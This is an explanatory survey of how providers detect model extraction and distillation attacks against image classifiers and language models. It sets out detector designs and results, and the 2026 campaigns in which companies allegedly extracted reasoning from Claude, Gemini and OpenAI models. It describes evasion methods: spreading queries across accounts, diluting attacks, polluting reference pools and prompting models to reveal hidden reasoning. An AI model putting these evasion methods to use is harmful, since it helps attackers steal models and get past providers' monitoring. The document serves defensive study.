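Here x + δ replaces the random variant x′, where δ is the small change that moves the encoding furthest. As in the earlier formulas, the inner maximum represents the attacker and the outer minimum represents the defender. The second term is still necessary because without it the encoder could give every image the same 256 numbers, which would detect every disguised query but also flag every customer.

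The defender has an advantage because the simulated attacker used in training can read the encoder's weights and compute the worst δ directly, while a real attacker never sees the encoder and learns about it mainly by losing accounts. Chen and colleagues estimated that each account lost to their detector would reveal about 5.6 bits of information.

The training covers only changes up to the limit ε, and a crop or rotation can be much larger than that when measured in pixels. An encoder that withstands the worst change within the limit may still fail to recognize a rotated image, so a careful defender would probably train on both kinds of change.

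With the encoder trained, the detector works in four steps:

1. It encodes each query and compares it with earlier queries from the same account.
2. It counts two queries as a similar pair if their encodings are closer than a cutoff.
3. It flags the account when similar pairs become more common than a threshold allows. The provider sets that threshold on ordinary traffic, so that honest accounts rarely reach it.
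4. The provider cancels the flagged account.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports that, in the original results, SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of honest accounts across 13 sets of image queries. Attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. The 0.05% figure is per account, unlike the earlier detector's 0.1% per query.

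These results are for SEAT as a whole. Measuring the effect of adversarial training alone would require running the same attacks against the same detector with an encoder trained only on random changes. The earlier experiments with the network-made disguise give good reason to expect a benefit, but they don't show how large it is.

### What the attacker pays

The "cost" that SEAT multiplies by 3.8 to 16 is the number of accounts an attacker uses. To see how the encoder affects that number, suppose an attacker wants 3,000 answers and sends 600 families of five related pictures, one family after another. Each family contains ten pairs. The provider cancels an account when it reaches 50 similar pairs, and the attacker opens a new one to continue.

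| Related pairs that the encoder recognises | Similar pairs per family | Queries before cancellation | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 25 | 120 |
| One in five | 2 | 125 | 24 |
| One in ten | 1 | 250 | 12 |
| None | 0 | No cancellation | 1 |

A disguise that hides nine out of ten query pairs from the detector cuts the number of accounts an attacker needs from 120 to 12. Adversarial training is supposed to raise that number again.

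A more careful attacker with five accounts open at once could send one picture from each family through each account. Each account would then carry 600 unrelated pictures, and even a perfect encoder would find no similar pairs within it. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) lists SEAT among the detectors that analyse one account at a time. *AdvQDet* (2024) presents a later detector, also with an adversarially tuned image encoder, that compares each query with those of all users. Splitting a family across accounts then no longer helps the attacker, but the detector has a much larger record to search.

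The cost of using 16 times as many accounts depends on the price of each account. Chen and colleagues quote $1.50 per 1,000 queries for Google's image service at the time, so 50,000 queries would cost $75. If an account costs $1 to set up, using 16 accounts instead of one raises the total from $76 to $91, which hardly matters. If each account needs a new phone number and payment card worth $50, the total rises from $125 to $875. The detector's effectiveness therefore depends on how strictly the provider checks new customers.

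An attacker who can't open more accounts can wait for the provider to delete old queries. The network-made disguise set off 97 alarms. Chen and colleagues calculated that if the provider kept queries for 100 hours, avoiding every alarm would take more than a year for one adversarial example. This figure doesn't apply to extraction, because the attacker can send other useful queries while waiting.

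### When the queries are unlike one another

Adversarial training teaches the encoder to recognise versions of the same picture, so it should make no difference when an attacker sends 50,000 different photographs. Yao and colleagues, who tested SEAT as a rival to their own detector, provide a partial check. They ran six extraction attacks with 50,000 queries each and judged each attack's queries in 100 batches of 500. The table shows the percentage of batches flagged, with two attacks in each of the middle columns.

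| Images | Altered real images | Generated images | Natural images | Honest batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91 and 90 | 75 and 77 | 55 and 45 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 74 and 77 | 89 and 85 | 65 and 55 | 4 |
| Faces | 89 and 79 | 79 and 90 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Skin lesions | 69 and 73 | 81 and 87 | 62 and 63 | 2 |

The face results fit the argument, since SEAT caught most batches of altered pictures and none of the natural ones. On the other three sets, it caught batches of natural pictures less often than altered ones, but still about half the time or more. At those rates, an account that keeps sending batches will soon be caught. If each batch has a 55% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of two batches is flagged is about 80%.

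So SEAT is not useless against natural images, but it is less clear why it catches them. One possible reason is that traffic signs look much like one another, as do skin lesions. The encoder may also place unfamiliar pictures close together, because Yao and colleagues built it from the served model and the attackers' photographs came from other collections. Neither explanation has much to do with disguise, so these detections are poor evidence for adversarial training. The researchers also don't specify whether their version of SEAT kept the adversarial part of the training, and describe only 20 rounds of fine-tuning.

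SEAT flagged far fewer extraction batches on CIFAR-10 when each held 50 queries instead of 500, catching only 5% to 14% of them. Fifty queries form 1,225 pairs, while 500 form 124,750, so a pair-based detector has very little to count in a short record. This is another reason attackers gain from spreading queries over many accounts.

Switching to natural images can also improve the copy. In tests on CIFAR-10 by Yao and colleagues, the correct label was among the top three guesses 55% and 63% of the time for copies made from altered images, and 97% and 95% of the time for copies made from natural images. The queries that SEAT caught least often were therefore the most useful to the attacker. However, the natural images came from CINIC-10, which partly overlaps with CIFAR-10, and few attackers will have such a close match. On traffic signs, copies made from natural images scored only 34%. One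 of the generator attacks reached 93%, but SEAT flagged 89 of that attack's 100 batches. A similarity detector can therefore still hinder an attacker who lacks a good collection of pictures.

Extraction is harder to detect from text queries, because someone distilling a language model can easily find thousands of varied prompts. When Liu and colleagues tried SEAT's original method on text, it flagged extractors hardly more often than honest users.

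## How does query monitoring tell extraction from ordinary use?

When an attacker sends thousands of unrelated queries, a provider can't detect the attack by looking for near-duplicates and must compare the traffic with something else. Detectors for image models have used the pattern of distances between an account's queries, the model's training data, and a neural network's reconstruction of each image. Newer detectors for language models compare whole batches of queries with past traffic. They work well on public data sets, but they detect an unusual mix of topics, which is not always a sign of extraction.

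### The pattern of distances within an account

PRADA, the detector that Juuti and colleagues built for image models, uses only the images an account sends and the classes the model assigns to them. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the researchers expected the distances between an honest customer's images to do roughly the same. An attacker who makes new images by altering old ones controls the distances. For example, a handwritten digit in MNIST has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.1 always moves the image by 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Hundreds of such changes produce a spike at 2.8 instead of a bell curve.

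PRADA looks for such spikes as follows:

1. For each new image, it finds the nearest stored image of the same class and records the distance. It stores the new image only if that distance is large enough, which saves memory.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean.
3. It computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic W, which is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes.
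4. It flags the account if W falls below a threshold δ.

The statistic is

W = ( Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎ )² / Σ ( xᵢ − x̄ )²

where x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in ascending order, x̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ reflect where the values of a normal sample should fall. For three distances, the constants are −0.707, 0 and 0.707. Distances of 2, 3 and 4 then give W = 2/2 = 1, while 2.8, 2.8 and 5.8 give W = 4.5/6 = 0.75.

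On MNIST, with its detection threshold δ set to 0.96, PRADA raised no false alarms and flagged two attacks that alter images, one after 120 queries and the other after 130. Both attacks began with 100 natural images, so PRADA caught them only 20 and 30 queries after they started sending altered ones. On traffic signs with δ = 0.87, it missed one of these attacks, T-RND, whose large steps happened to produce distances that resembled those of ordinary queries. Raising δ to 0.94 caught T-RND after 440 queries, but it also caused many false alarms for a simulated car that sent one photograph after another of the same sign as it drove closer.

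An attacker who is caught early may already have a useful copy. On MNIST, the T-RND attacker's copy reached 83% agreement with the original model using only the 100 natural images, compared with 98% after 102,400 queries.

An attacker can restore the normal pattern by adding useless queries, but Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes three to ten extra queries for every useful one, even if the attacker knows δ. The true number may be higher, because they calculated the distances the extra queries would need but did not make the images. Several simple ways of making them, such as adding random noise to natural pictures, failed to fool the detector.

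### Distance from the training data

FDINet, the detector by Yao and colleagues, compares each query with the provider's training images. It measures the distance between features, the numbers that the served model's layers compute on the way to an answer:

I(l, j) = ‖ F_l(x) − F_l(a_j) ‖

Here x is the query, F_l is the output of layer l, and a_j is an "anchor", a training image that the model confidently puts in the same class as x. With 100 anchors and five layers, a CIFAR-10 query yields 500 distances. A small classifier uses these distances to label the query as either suspected extraction or ordinary use. FDINet flags the account if the share of suspected extraction queries in a batch exceeds a threshold, set three standard deviations above the average for ordinary traffic. For batches of 500 CIFAR-10 images the threshold was 0.48, so FDINet flagged an account only if at least 241 queries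 in a batch were labeled as suspected extraction.

The classifier's vote on a single query is unreliable. On traffic signs, it voted "extraction" for up to 44% of an honest client's queries. Judging queries in batches gave much better results, as the table's comparison with PRADA shows. The table gives the percentage of 500-query batches that each detector flagged. Each of the middle columns covers two attacks.

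| Images | Detector | Altered real images | Generated images | Natural images | Honest batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PRADA | 100 and 100 | 30 and 19 | 28 and 39 | up to 36 |
| CIFAR-10 | FDINet | 91 and 93 | 100 and 100 | 90 and 92 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | PRADA | 97 and 97 | 1 and 16 | 0 and 1 | 9 |
| Traffic signs | FDINet | 88 and 87 | 100 and 100 | 100 and 95 | 0 |
| Faces | PRADA | 100 and 100 | 5 and 9 | 3 and 1 | 6 |
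| Faces | FDINet | 95 and 96 | 100 and 100 | 93 and 93 | 0 |
| Skin lesions | PRADA | 98 and 98 | 23 and 34 | 28 and 26 | 1 |
| Skin lesions | FDINet | 94 and 94 | 100 and 100 | 100 and 80 | 0 |

PRADA caught nearly every batch of altered images, as its design would suggest. On the first three image sets, it flagged extraction batches of generated or natural images about as often as batches from honest users. FDINet caught most extraction batches of every kind. With batches of 50, it flagged 80% to 100% of extraction batches and at most 4.1% of batches from honest users. PRADA flagged nothing at that size, presumably because it needs more than 100 distances to start.

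However, the test favoured FDINet in two ways. First, its classifier learns from examples of foreign images, and for three of the four image sets these came from the same collection as the attackers' natural images, though the pictures were different. A real provider couldn't count on guessing an attacker's source so well. This advantage probably doesn't explain the whole result, because FDINet still caught 93% of the natural-image batches in the face-image test, where the collections differed. Second, the honest queries came from the same data sets as the training images. Customers with unusual cameras or backgrounds might cause more false alarms.

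FDINet can also look for accounts that work together. After setting aside accounts that look honest, it compares the distances from two accounts, u and v, with a t-test:

t = ( ū − v̄ ) / ( s √( 1/n_u + 1/n_v ) )

where ū and v̄ are the mean distances, s measures their spread, and n_u and n_v are the sample sizes. If the test finds no significant difference (a p-value above 0.05), FDINet treats the accounts as colluding. In a simulation with 100 clients, of which 2 to 20 colluded, its accuracy was above 91%.

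This rule is risky because a small sample often shows no significant difference even between unrelated accounts. The simulation avoided this problem by giving every client 50,000 queries, but a real attacker would spread the queries across accounts so that each sends only a few. As written, the accuracy formula also counts only pairs of accounts that the attacker controls, so it doesn't measure how often the test wrongly links unrelated accounts.

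Yao and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector. They used a publicly available network to alter each query slightly, so that its features moved closer to those of a training image. On CIFAR-10, this cut detection of the KnockoffNets attack from at least 80% to 32% in the worst case. The detector still caught most other attacks easily. Adding ordinary-looking images to the queries also evaded detection, but it raised the total number of queries to between 2.5 and 5.8 times the original.

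### One query or several

A detector that could judge each query by itself would not need account histories, and an attacker would gain nothing by splitting queries over many accounts. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to build such a detector in *SAME* by redrawing each image. They trained a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in hidden parts of a picture, on the provider's training images, so it should redraw familiar kinds of picture well and unfamiliar ones badly.

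This doesn't work for slightly altered training images, which the network redraws almost as well as the originals. The researchers therefore added an auxiliary model, trained to give the served model's answers when it sees redrawn images. On altered images, the two models tend to disagree. The score combines both signals:

S(x) = α ‖ x − x̂ ‖² + (1 − α) ‖ F(x) − F_aux(x̂) ‖²

Here x̂ is the redrawn image, F the served model, F_aux the auxiliary model, and α a weight between 0 and 1. The provider treats a query as extraction if S(x) exceeds a threshold.

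On MNIST, SAME could catch 95% of KnockoffNets queries while flagging 1.3% of honest ones. On CIFAR-10, catching 95% meant flagging 44% of honest queries, or 57% when the attack altered real images. No provider could act on so many false alarms, though SAME still did better than two rival methods on most of these tests.

Extraction is much easier to tell from ordinary use when a detector combines several queries from the same sender. Suppose that honest queries have an average suspicion score of 0, extraction queries have an average of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold that catches 95% of single extraction queries also flags 36% of honest ones. If the detector averages the scores of eight independent queries, the standard deviation falls to 0.35. It can then catch 95% of extraction batches while flagging about 0.003% of honest ones.

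Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, put this into practice. Their detector, ADD, keeps the features of an account's most recent queries and sorts them by predicted class. For each class, it compares the mean μ and covariance Σ (how the features vary together) with those of the training images:

d = ‖ μ_r − μ_a ‖² + tr[ Σ_r + Σ_a − 2( Σ_r Σ_a )^½ ]

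where r stands for the training reference, a for the account, and tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal. For a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If cats in the training data have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and an account's cats have 7 and 2, then d = 4 + 1 = 5. ADD weights each class by its share of the account's queries, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold.

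With a window of eight queries, ADD distinguished CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images perfectly. A detector that used the served model's confidence on single queries had to flag 34% of honest queries to catch 95% of extraction queries. When honest customers sent CIFAR-like photographs from a collection other than the training data, ADD flagged 1.1% of their queries with a window of 16, compared with 58% for the confidence method and 49% for PRADA.

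ADD relies on honest queries resembling the training data more closely than extraction queries do. That is plausible for a classifier of skin lesions. But a general chatbot is trained on a vast range of text, so a maths problem resembles its training data just as closely whether a student or an extractor sends it. For language models, past traffic is a better reference than the training data.

### Comparing a window of text with past traffic

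Liu and colleagues took this approach in June 2026. They ask whether a traffic window, a batch of 1,500 queries from one or many accounts, has the same mix of content as ordinary traffic. Their detector works in five steps:

1. An off-the-shelf sentence encoder converts each query into numbers that reflect its meaning.
2. The provider sets aside a pool of past queries that it believes to be honest.
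3. It draws 1,000 pairs of batches from this pool, measures the difference within each pair, and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile. This step uses no examples of extraction.
4. For each incoming window, the detector measures the difference from 20 batches of past traffic and averages the results.
5. It flags the window if the average exceeds the threshold.

The measure of difference is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

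MMD² = (average of k(x, x′)) + (average of k(y, y′)) − 2 × (average of k(x, y))

The first average runs over all pairs of different queries in the reference batch, the second over all such pairs in the incoming window, and the third over all pairs with one query from each. The kernel k measures the similarity of two queries, which is 1 when their encodings are identical and falls towards 0 as the encodings move apart. If the two batches have the same mix of content, queries are as similar across batches as within them, and the terms cancel.

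In a simplified example, let the kernel k be 1 for two queries on the same topic and 0 otherwise. Suppose that half of ordinary traffic is about coding, 30% about writing and 20% about medicine. The chance that two ordinary queries share a topic is then 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Suppose also that an extractor sends only medical questions.

| Incoming window | Average within reference | Average within window | Average between them | MMD² |
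|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 5% extraction | 0.38 | 0.3645 | 0.3710 | 0.0025 |
| 10% extraction | 0.38 | 0.3538 | 0.3620 | 0.0098 |
| Only extraction | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

The score grows with the square of the share of queries used for extraction. Halving that share from 10% to 5% cuts the score to a quarter, so diluting an attack with ordinary queries quickly makes it harder to detect.

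### Results on fourteen sets of queries

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on fourteen pairs of data sets, each with one set of extraction queries and one of honest queries. For comparison, they adapted older detectors to the same encodings and windows. One was CAP, which Kulkarni, Boenisch and Dziedzic proposed in 2026 for language models adapted with trained prompts. CAP scores how much of the encoding space a stream of queries covers and alters the model's answers accordingly. In its original tests, this cut the accuracy of copies from 86–94% to 51–53%, while honest users still got 79–88% accuracy. Liu and colleagues used only CAP's score and left the answers unchanged. Another older detector, the Mahalanobis method, measures how far queries lie from the centre of honest traffic, allowing for how spread out that traffic is.

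The table shows the percentage of windows that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Honest windows | 5% extraction | 10% extraction | Only extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 100 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 100 |
| CAP, score only | 16.8 | 26.4 | 34.8 | 95.4 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 77.8 |

MMD also detected every window in which extraction made up 25% or 50% of the queries. When extraction made up 5%, only the Mahalanobis method had a higher detection rate, but it raised almost fifty times as many false alarms. Its threshold was effectively looser, so the two detection rates aren't directly comparable.

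A 95th-percentile threshold should flag about 5% of honest windows, but this one flagged only 0.3%. The low rate seems to come from the averaging in step 4. The researchers set the threshold using single comparisons, which vary more than averages of 20. When they scored each window with a single comparison, the false positive rate was 5.3%, and five comparisons were enough to lower it to 0.3%.

The older detectors did worst with their original rules. PRADA flagged 49.0% of extraction streams and 51.6% of honest ones, so its alarms were no help in telling them apart. SEAT, which counts similar pairs of queries within an account, flagged 15.0% of extractors and 14.3% of honest users. CAP's score flagged 21.4% of extractors and 1.9% of honest users.

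Judging text queries one at a time also showed little promise. DATE, a detector of unusual text, scored a random extraction query higher than a random ordinary one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. The Mahalanobis method did so 70.1% of the time.

MMD's detection rates varied widely around their averages, depending on the pair. In twelve of the fourteen pairs, the extraction queries came from Wikipedia text and the honest ones from standard data sets of reviews, news, questions and other short texts. Telling Wikipedia text from film reviews is fairly easy, and against one set of reviews MMD caught every window with 5% extraction queries. It caught only 4% of such windows in two pairs whose honest queries were questions about Wikipedia passages. With 10% extraction queries, it caught 61% and 51% of windows in those two pairs and at least 99% in the other twelve.

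Only one pair used honest queries from real chatbot conversations. It compared generated medical questions with medical questions from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. MMD caught 47% of these windows at 5% extraction and all of them at 10%. This is probably the best guide to how the detector would handle a realistic campaign, but it is a single pair, and the detection rate at 5% extraction varied widely between runs.

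### Window size

The detector rarely catches diluted attacks when windows are small. In tests on five of the pairs, when 5% of the queries in a window were extraction queries, MMD caught 1.2% of windows holding 100 queries and 74.4% of windows holding 1,500. When 10% were extraction queries, it caught 4.8% and 93.6%. The false positive rate never exceeded 1.2%.

In the three-topic example, chance differences in topic mix between two batches of 100 ordinary queries typically move the score by about 0.013, which is more than the 0.0098 that 10% extraction adds. With 1,500 queries in each batch, the chance variation falls to about 0.0009, so even the 0.0025 that 5% extraction adds is larger than the chance variation.

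Lowering the threshold can also improve detection. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, MMD caught 83.6% of windows in which 5% of queries were extraction, but the false positive rate rose from 0.0% to 1.6%. The choice of encoder mattered about as much, with detection at the same 5% level ranging from 52% to 72% across five encoders.

Larger windows delay detection, because an account that sends 50 queries a day would take a month to fill one. A provider can fill windows faster by pooling accounts, but an alarm then shows only that something in the batch is unusual, and the provider still has to find the accounts responsible.

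### Extraction queries in the reference data

The detector relies on a pool of past traffic that is assumed to contain no extraction queries. A provider may include some by accident if it missed them earlier, and a patient attacker could put them there on purpose. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding extraction queries to the pool and recalculating the threshold. The last three columns show the percentage of windows flagged.

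| Extraction in the reference pool | Honest windows | 5% extraction | 10% extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 59.7 | 90.0 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 31.0 | 88.6 |
| 5% | 62.7 | 0.3 | 57.4 |
| 10% | 93.9 | 62.6 | 0.0 |

The figures follow from the MMD score's dependence on the difference between the window's extraction share and the pool's. When the window's share was five percentage points above or below the pool's, the detector flagged 57% to 63% of windows, and at a difference of ten points it flagged 90% to 94%. With 10% extraction in the pool, it therefore flagged nearly all honest windows and none of the windows with 10% extraction. It still flagged every window of pure extraction.

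Heavy pollution would be easy to notice because it would cause a sudden surge in alarms. But pollution of 1% halved detection at 5% extraction without raising the false positive rate, so a provider watching only its false alarms would miss it. Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a trusted set of queries, controlling updates to the pool, and checking it against recent traffic.

### Attackers who choose their queries to fit in

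An attacker who knows about the detector can pick queries that resemble honest traffic. Liu and colleagues tried two versions of this approach against a model that judges whether a film review is positive or negative. One penalised queries that would raise the MMD score, and the other picked queries close to honest ones. The last two columns describe the copy trained on that model's answers. All figures are in percent.

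| Query selection | Detection at 5% extraction | Detection at 10% or more | Copy's accuracy | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 84 | 100 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| Penalty on MMD | 70 | 100 | 67.4 | 70.1 |
| Close to honest queries | 78 | 100 | 67.1 | 70.9 |

Evasion made the attacker's copy much worse and did little to reduce detection. The copy's advantage over guessing, which gets about half of the reviews right, fell by about a third, from 26 points to 17. Detection fell by at most 14 points at a 5% share and didn't fall at higher shares.

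This is encouraging for defenders, but it was only one task, on which the detector already worked well. Both methods also only selected among queries, whereas an attacker could rewrite each query in the style of ordinary users while keeping its content. Liu and colleagues say they did not test paraphrasing or other stronger attacks.

### From public data sets to real traffic

The honest windows in these tests were random samples from the same data set as the reference pool, so they had nearly the same mix of content. Real customers differ from one another. In the three-topic example, a hospital that sends only medical questions would score 0.98, the same as an extractor. Pooling the hospital's queries with those of other customers would lower its score, but pooling would also hide an extractor. Ordinary traffic also changes from week to week, which random samples from a fixed data set don't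 capture.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* tested MMD on a year of WildChat conversations, with thresholds set from earlier weeks. The thresholds were meant to give a 1% false positive rate, but MMD flagged 11.6% of the traffic windows that contained no attack. The study then added extraction campaigns of 50 accounts, which made up at least 14% of the accounts in a window. MMD caught 60% of campaigns that used generated maths problems, 32% of those that used generated coding tasks, and 1% of those that used a broad mix of instructions. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, MMD had caught every window in which 25% of the traffic was extraction, so the public data sets used in those tests seem to have made detection much easier.

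The study's own detector looks for groups of accounts whose topics shift together:

1. It summarises each account's queries as a topic fingerprint and compares it with traffic from the previous four weeks.
2. It finds the group of accounts whose fingerprints deviate most strongly in the same direction.
3. It scores how tightly the group's queries cluster on a broad scale relative to a fine one. Extraction queries tend to share a subject without repeating each other, while honest users who paste the same template send near-copies.
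4. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold set from whole past weeks.

Calibrated in this way, the detector flagged 0.7% of windows without an attack. It caught 93% of the maths campaigns and 62% of the coding campaigns, but only 1% of the broad ones. Its lead over MMD is partly due to a threshold that holds up better over time. When both detectors were adjusted afterwards to a 1% false positive rate, the new detector caught 80% of the maths campaigns and MMD caught 58%. When the new detector raised an alarm, at least 94% of the accounts it identified belonged to the attacker, but it identified only 12% to 31% of the attacker's accounts.

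The detector also raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks when a simulated honest customer tested the model by running a standard set of maths questions from three or ten accounts. It raised alarms for distillation just as often.

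## What have AI companies seen in real extraction campaigns?

The detectors in the previous section were tested on simulated attackers. In 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI described real campaigns against their models, the largest involving more than 151 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer. The three companies detected much of this traffic by finding links between accounts and spotting prompts that were repeated across many of them. The disclosures are good evidence that extraction happens on a large scale, but much weaker evidence of how much goes unnoticed or how much it helped the accused companies.

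### The campaigns that companies disclosed

On 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The prompts were designed to make Gemini print its full reasoning, which it normally shows only in summary. They covered a wide range of tasks, and Google concluded that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the attack in real time and "lowered the risk", which leaves open how much reasoning got out. Google did not name any company, but said that extraction attempts came from private firms and researchers all over the world.

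Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000, about 1% of the total. MiniMax mostly wanted examples of coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which gave DeepSeek a reward signal for training its own model.

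In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further activity by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them.

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
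| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Extraction probably grew, but the comparison is rough. Anthropic gave no period for the February figures, and it had improved its detection in the meantime. An exchange also isn't the same as a training example, since Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already extracted.

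OpenAI's case was much smaller. The campaign began on 1 July at low volume and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI had fully disrupted it by 28 July. The company said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core, but it wasn't sure that all the users belonged to one operation. It also said that the requests had not necessarily succeeded. In August, independent researchers reported an attack that exposed hidden reasoning in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The attack stopped working after the three companies acknowledged the report.

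### How heavily the campaigns used each account

The campaigns differed enormously in how many requests they sent through each account. The last column below shows the reported requests divided by accounts and days, so it gives only rough averages.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
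| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed to Claude | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

An account that sends 860 requests a day is fairly conspicuous, but one that sends two or six looks like an ordinary user, so a provider has to connect it with other accounts to detect a campaign. The OpenAI figure counts only the requests that fitted the extraction pattern, and those users may have sent others.

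### What gave the campaigns away

In *China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities*, the Center for a New American Security (2026), a Washington think tank, sorts the available signals into four kinds: what the sender asks for, whose account they use, where on the network they connect from, and how they behave over time.

The most direct signal of extraction in a prompt is a request for the model's reasoning, although students also ask for step-by-step explanations. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer. DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind answers that were already complete. Another company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for getting at the reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

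Many similar prompts are stronger evidence of extraction than any single prompt. Anthropic published an approximation of one common prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. A consultant might write the same thing for ordinary work. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

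Payment details and timing can link accounts to the same campaign. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, as if a program were spreading the work among them. Many campaigns used proxy services, which resell access to American models in countries where the models aren't sold. One such network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with those of unrelated customers.

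Banning accounts one at a time does little against these networks. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The accounts in the first pool had disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections through home internet lines, which made them look like separate people. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network and act against all its accounts together.

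The amount of use is another signal. In September 2026, three American agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They recommend that providers monitor three things:

- use that is out of proportion to the subscription;
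- maximum use from the moment an account opens;
- volumes typical of a large business.

The agencies say that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. Suppose a subscription allows 100 requests an hour. One person who sends ten an hour for eight hours uses 80 a day, while a team that shares the account around the clock can use 2,400. A new account that runs at its limit from the first hour is also suspicious, because someone who expects a ban within days has a strong incentive to use up the allowance quickly. But a business that moves a finished application between providers also starts at full volume. These signals are better for choosing which accounts to examine than for deciding which to ban.

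A sudden switch to a different model can also help identify an extraction campaign. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Honest developers also rush to try new models, so this signal is mainly useful when accounts that already seem connected all switch together.

No single company sees all these signals. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing. Routing services, which pass requests to many models, can replace the customer's credentials and network address with their own. Proxy services can disguise the buyer's identity, location and habits, but they still have to send the prompt to the model, as the Center for a New American Security points out. The prompt is therefore the only signal that always reaches whoever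 runs the model.

### From accounts to companies

A provider can find a campaign without knowing who runs it. To name a company, Anthropic relied on network addresses, the technical data attached to requests, features of the senders' infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It expressed high confidence in all three of its February attributions, though the evidence it described varied:

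- It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers.
- It matched data in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff.
- It identified MiniMax from request data and infrastructure, then compared the timing with the company's public product plans.

The links to named employees are the most persuasive evidence. An employee might use Claude for a private project, but not for millions of coordinated exchanges. A match with product plans is weaker on its own, because AI companies release models so often that many dates would fit. Anthropic shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, but its public reports describe the evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders can't check it.

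Shared proxy networks also make it difficult to count each company's exchanges. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. When companies share an account, investigators have to assign each request to a company. Mistakes in doing so could move many exchanges from one company's total to another's, even if all the companies were involved.

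OpenAI, which has its own logs, provides some support. In a February letter to a US House committee, it said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically and had found ways around its access restrictions, as quoted by Just Security. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes another part of the letter, about Chinese developers moving from extracting reasoning to pipelines that also generate and clean data. OpenAI and Anthropic later both connected Moonshot with attempts to extract reasoning. Their separate records make the case stronger than one company's would, but they share indicators and so may not have reached their conclusions independently.

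### Relayed and purchased conversations

In several of the September cases, the questions came from real users. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded requests from customers of its Kimi model to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as Kimi's. This accounts for the nearly 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning from them for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers itself, but later replayed their saved sessions to Claude to produce training data.

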